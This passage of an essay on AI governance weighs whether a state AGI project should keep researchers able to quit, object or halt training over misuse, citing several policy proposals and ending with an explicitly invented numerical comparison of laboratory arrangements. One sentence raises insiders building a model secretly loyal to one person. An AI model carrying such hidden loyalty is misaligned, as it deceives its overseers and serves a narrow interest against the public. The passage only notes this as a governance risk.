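People who can't strike do sometimes respond by putting less effort into their work. In New Jersey, where the police may not strike, arbitrators settled some pay disputes by choosing either the union's offer or the employer's. Alexandre Mas found in a 2006 study that in the months after the police lost, they made fewer arrests and reported crime rose, compared with places where they won. The drop was larger the further the award fell below the union's request. Mas and Alan Krueger also linked a bitter dispute at a Firestone factory in Illinois in the 1990s to an increase in defective tires.

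Withholding effort is a poor way to change how an employer uses a model, though. If researchers hide the slowdown, the director may blame a difficult problem or a bad manager and never learn that they object to a weapon. If they explain it, they are openly refusing to work and can expect discipline. A slowdown may also harm the wrong part of the project. If researchers took less care over safety tests, the state could end up with a weapon that was just as powerful but less reliable.

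It is also hard to prove afterwards that anyone held back. After the Second World War, Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German nuclear program, encouraged the idea that he and his colleagues had avoided giving Hitler a bomb. Most historians doubt that they held back deliberately, and think scientific mistakes and a shortage of resources better explain the failure.

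## Choosing rules that keep exit open, and the case against doing so

Researchers who can't afford to leave can still slow down or object in private, but a government that set up a state AI project could choose rules that gave researchers stronger ways to resist. People disagree about whether it should. Rules that help researchers resist a misuse of AI would also help them resist an elected government, and could let secrets reach that government's rivals.

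### Whether researchers should have this power

The main argument for keeping exit open comes from Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), though that paper is about the number of projects rather than their staff. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. If one project replaced several, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to detect wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Insiders could more easily build a model that was secretly loyal to one person. The government could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but its leaders could abandon those rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

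If a state AI project were as secret as the Manhattan Project, its researchers would be among the few people able to raise the alarm about misuse. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew what the Manhattan Project was building, and Harry Truman did not know until he became president (Bostrom 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*). The AI researchers might learn of a misuse before almost any elected politician did. They would be a better check on the government if they could afford to resign over it.

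The main objection is that nobody elected the researchers. Congress might approve a program, and 50 specialists could then stop it by threatening to quit, perhaps for a cause most voters reject or for more money. Researchers might also use their power against oversight. The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023 defeated a nonprofit board whose job was to supervise the company, and some of those employees had valuable shares at stake.

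Defenders can reply that a resignation is not a veto, because the government can carry on with everyone who stays. This reply is strong when a project has hundreds of people with similar skills, but weak when four people can halt the largest training runs by resigning, since their private opinions could then decide public policy. Rules that make it easy for many researchers to leave are therefore more defensible than an arrangement that makes a few of them indispensable.

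### The security case for keeping people in

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, argue for much tighter control. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff and former intelligence officers, and concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. They argue that guarding the model weights would not be enough, because an expert can pass on a training secret in ten minutes, saving a rival billions of dollars and months of experiments.

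Harris and Harris would have a national project examine researchers' families and travel, monitor their communications and sometimes inspect their personal phones. Research would move to new sites far from cities. Laboratories could dismiss people based on background checks without facing wrongful termination lawsuits. Harris and Harris accept that this would slow the work and put some people off, but expect many of the best researchers to join anyway because they see the work as a calling.

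Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and the published report has long redactions, so outsiders cannot check how much China has stolen. The point about conversations does not depend on the amount stolen, since anyone who resigns will still know such secrets.

Forethought replies that a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several laboratories. With two secure laboratories, an unhappy researcher can move from one to the other and stay under the same protection, whereas with only one, the best remaining frontier job may be abroad. Supporters of a single project could rightly answer that a second laboratory means more people to watch, especially if the two share their methods.

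Researchers who feel free to object can also improve security. Some of the evidence in Harris and Harris came from laboratory employees whose executives had dismissed their warnings about weak defenses. Harris and Harris want whistleblower protections, a duty to report problems, and regular contact between technical staff and the people overseeing the project. But staff may be reluctant to speak to overseers if their employer monitors their messages and can easily fire them.

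### Rules that would protect leaving or objecting

**Two or more laboratories** with separate managements would give researchers another frontier employer. The United States did this with nuclear weapons in 1952, when it founded a second design laboratory. The main drawback is that the laboratories would divide the available computing power and might duplicate each other's work. Forethought thinks that combining all the computing power would speed up research, but that bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could cancel out the gain.

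Two laboratories funded by the same ministry may compete for staff yet accept the same uses of their work. If the ministry judges each director by results, both directors will want the best people, so a researcher can use an offer from one to bargain with the other over salary, colleagues or research topics. But neither director gains by refusing a military use, because the ministry would give the work and the money to the other.

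Private companies can end up in the same position if the government is their main buyer, as Bostrom notes about the defense industry. To give researchers a real choice, each laboratory would need its own long-term budget and the right to refuse a particular use of its work without losing that budget. Even then, a later government could cap salaries, tell the directors to stop recruiting from each other, or merge the laboratories.

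Forethought also suggests limiting a central project to pretraining and safety testing. The project would share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. People who adapt models would keep several possible employers, but pretraining specialists would have only one.

**Contractor-run laboratories** would keep pay more flexible and let staff strike over pay. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed doubted that the government could run a frontier project well day to day. One option they mention is for the Department of Energy to sponsor a group of contractor-run research centers. The government would then have to share its secrets with the contractors' managers as well as its own.

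A contractor that objected to a use of its work could also lose the contract. Los Alamos got new operators in 2006 and 2018 and kept designing nuclear weapons for the same department. If the staff transfer to the new operator, the old operator's objection achieves little.

**Clearances that move with the person** would let a researcher leave one secure employer and start at another without a new investigation. Harris and Harris think the government's process is too slow and overlooks useful information. They propose that it accept faster private background checks and expand the program that lets national laboratories hire foreigners. Quicker checks would help researchers change jobs, but they would also make it easier for the laboratory to replace those who left, so a departure would do less damage. The government would have to keep monitoring people between jobs, and a portable clearance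 would be little use if there were no second employer. An official could still destroy a career by withdrawing the clearance, unless the holder could appeal to someone independent of the laboratory.

**Paid waiting periods**, like Google DeepMind's garden leave, could replace unpaid bans on joining another employer. If the single employer in the running example had to pay a departing researcher's $4 million salary for a year, it would lose $7 million that year instead of $3 million, and the researcher would lose nothing. This would make the threat to leave more credible and more damaging.

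If 50 people left each year, their salaries would cost $200 million, far less than the roughly $300 billion that Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to invest in 2025. But some people might resign just to get a paid year off, and the government might keep extending the wait. Some secrets, such as a weapon's weaknesses, could still be dangerous after a year, while the researcher's skills would be out of date.

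**A right to refuse particular work** would let someone object without resigning. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on workplace safety law, where the Supreme Court held in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) that an employer cannot punish workers for refusing a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. A similar right for AI researchers would cover only their own duties and not stop the project.

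A researcher would lose little by using this right to refuse, but it would also put little pressure on the employer. If five of the 20 people who could do a task refused, the director would give it to the others, though the work might stop if 18 refused. Managers might also quietly deny promotions to people who refused, or keep the purpose of the work secret.

Hastings-Woodhouse goes further on safety, suggesting that any member of the technical staff should be able to halt a training run that seems dangerous. Extending the pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. Someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project, so Hastings-Woodhouse also considers letting staff only request a pause, but warns that the review might come too late.

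**An employment agreement with allied countries** would let a researcher who left the American project take a frontier job in, say, Britain or Japan. The United States would have to trust its allies with what such researchers knew. The agreement would fail if the United States could also decide how the allies used AI, or if the allies gave up their own projects.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany found a joint project and ban frontier training outside it. Researchers would lose the chance to join an allied competitor. In return, other governments would have some control over how the project used AI. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough for most decisions, but decisions to deploy models would need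 a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

Under the same proposal, allies could also use the threat of exit themselves, by threatening to ban their citizens from working on American projects if Washington excluded the allies. Belfield suggests that they could build a rival project, using Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. That would give researchers a real second employer. But Belfield doubts that East Asian countries would defy the United States while they rely on it for defense, and thinks the allies would much rather join an American project.

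**An independent body that hears objections** would help people who stay. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a process modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would review a technical dispute. The employee could stay anonymous, speak through a representative, and appeal the result. A civilian board of technical experts would sit above the panel, with legal power to stop the project from training a new model or using it internally. Reviews would take time, and more people would have to see the project's secrets.

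The board would judge technical safety and stay out of strategic decisions as far as possible. A researcher who thought a model was too dangerous to train could report it to the board. One who thought the model was safe but objected to the government using it for surveillance would probably have to take that objection elsewhere. Legal protection is uncertain, because nobody has tested whether whistleblower laws cover people who use such a channel. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests amending the law to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

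Board members might hesitate to block something the president wanted if the president could fire them at will. Forethought questions more generally what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its overseers. It tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do more harm than good. In its 2026 proposal, it tentatively favors an international project, partly because allied governments would be harder to ignore than a domestic board.

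### What the published plans contain

Six plans and proposals include some of these rules or something close to them.

| Proposal | Who would build frontier AI | Provisions that bear on researchers' power |
|---|---|---|
| Harris and Harris | A public-private partnership under government supervision | Possible contractor-run centers; faster vetting; whistleblower protection |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | One project under direct government control | A panel for objections, with appeal; pauses that staff can start; a board with binding powers |
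| Belfield | Companies in partnership with the US and allied governments | Companies and allies that could withdraw |
| Forethought, 2024 | Several projects, or one with limited tasks | Competing employers; companies that adapt the central project's models |
| Forethought, 2026 | One or more companies under contract to an international body | Contractor-run development; allied votes on major decisions |
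| Bostrom | One or more publicly traded companies under government rules | Private employers; government promises not to nationalize them |

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The national project ranks first for security but last for resistance to misuse. The allied project is the most resistant to misuse but the least feasible. These rankings are Belfield's judgments, but they show the same conflict between security and restraint as the dispute over researchers.

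Private ownership does not guarantee researchers a choice of employers. In one version of Bostrom's plan, a private company buys its competitors while the government waives antitrust law and limits other companies' access to chips, which would leave researchers with a single employer.

### Comparing three arrangements

A worked example can compare a closed government laboratory, two contractor-run laboratories and licensed private companies. The numbers are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

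Suppose 400 researchers know that their employer's model will be used for surveillance and want to stop this. As in the running example, each adds 10, has a replacement value of 3 and bargains on equal terms. The amount each would give up to avoid working on surveillance varies, spread evenly from almost nothing to 4. Ending the surveillance use would cost the employer 200. Pay stays at the level already agreed.

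The arrangements differ in where a researcher could go to avoid the surveillance work:

- In the closed laboratory, the best other job is worth 0.5 after the costs of moving and waiting.
- Each contractor-run laboratory would pay 6 for the other's staff, but the ministry requires both to accept the surveillance. The best job that avoids it is worth 1.
- In the private market, a rival company that refuses surveillance work offers 6. Each person who joins it does the old company a further 1 of harm.

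The last two rows of the table change one assumption each.

| Arrangement | Pay | Researcher's loss from leaving | Number who would leave | Employer's loss per person | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed government laboratory | 3.75 | 3.25 | 75 | 3.25 | 244 |
| Two contractor-run laboratories | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Licensed companies, one free to refuse | 6.5 | 0.5 | 350 | 1.5 | 525 |
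| Licensed companies, all required to accept | 6.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two contractor-run laboratories, pay fixed at 4 | 4 | 3 | 100 | 3 | 300 |

The private company would lose 525 by refusing, so it would do better to end the surveillance. The closed laboratory would also do better to end it, but by a smaller margin. The contractor-run laboratories could refuse safely because nobody would quit. Competition for staff has raised pay, so a researcher who resigns loses more and the ministry loses less. Fixing pay at 4 would reverse this.

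The ranking depends most on the assumption that any company may refuse the work. If the license requires every company to accept it, the private arrangement falls from first place to a tie for last with the contractors.

The strength of the objections matters too. If they ranged up to 8 instead of 4, about 238 people would leave the closed laboratory and it would lose 772 as a result, while the private company would lose 563. The closed laboratory would then lose the most, because it pays researchers so much less than they are worth to it.

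Its second place in the table is fragile, though. If the laboratory could tell how much each person minded, it could keep all 75 with raises that cost about 28 in total. A fixed pay scale might prevent this, since raising everyone's pay enough to keep the most determined objector would cost 300. Secrecy would help the laboratory more. If only 100 of the 400 knew about the surveillance, about 19 would leave and the laboratory would lose roughly 60. And if AI improved until the laboratory could get 9 from each position without the researcher, it would lose only 94 even if 375 researchers left.

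The protective rules could change the result as much as the choice of employer does. If researchers could take an allied job worth 3 that avoided surveillance work, 200 of them would leave the closed laboratory, raising its loss from 244 to 400. A year's paid waiting period, averaged over four years, would raise the loss to about 654. Critics of researchers' power could cite the same figure, because the staff could then block a program worth far more than 200 to the government, even if most voters supported it.

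Researchers would also achieve more by winning in the closed laboratory, since nobody else could supply the model. If one private company gave in to its researchers, other companies could take over the surveillance, as they took over Project Maven from Google.
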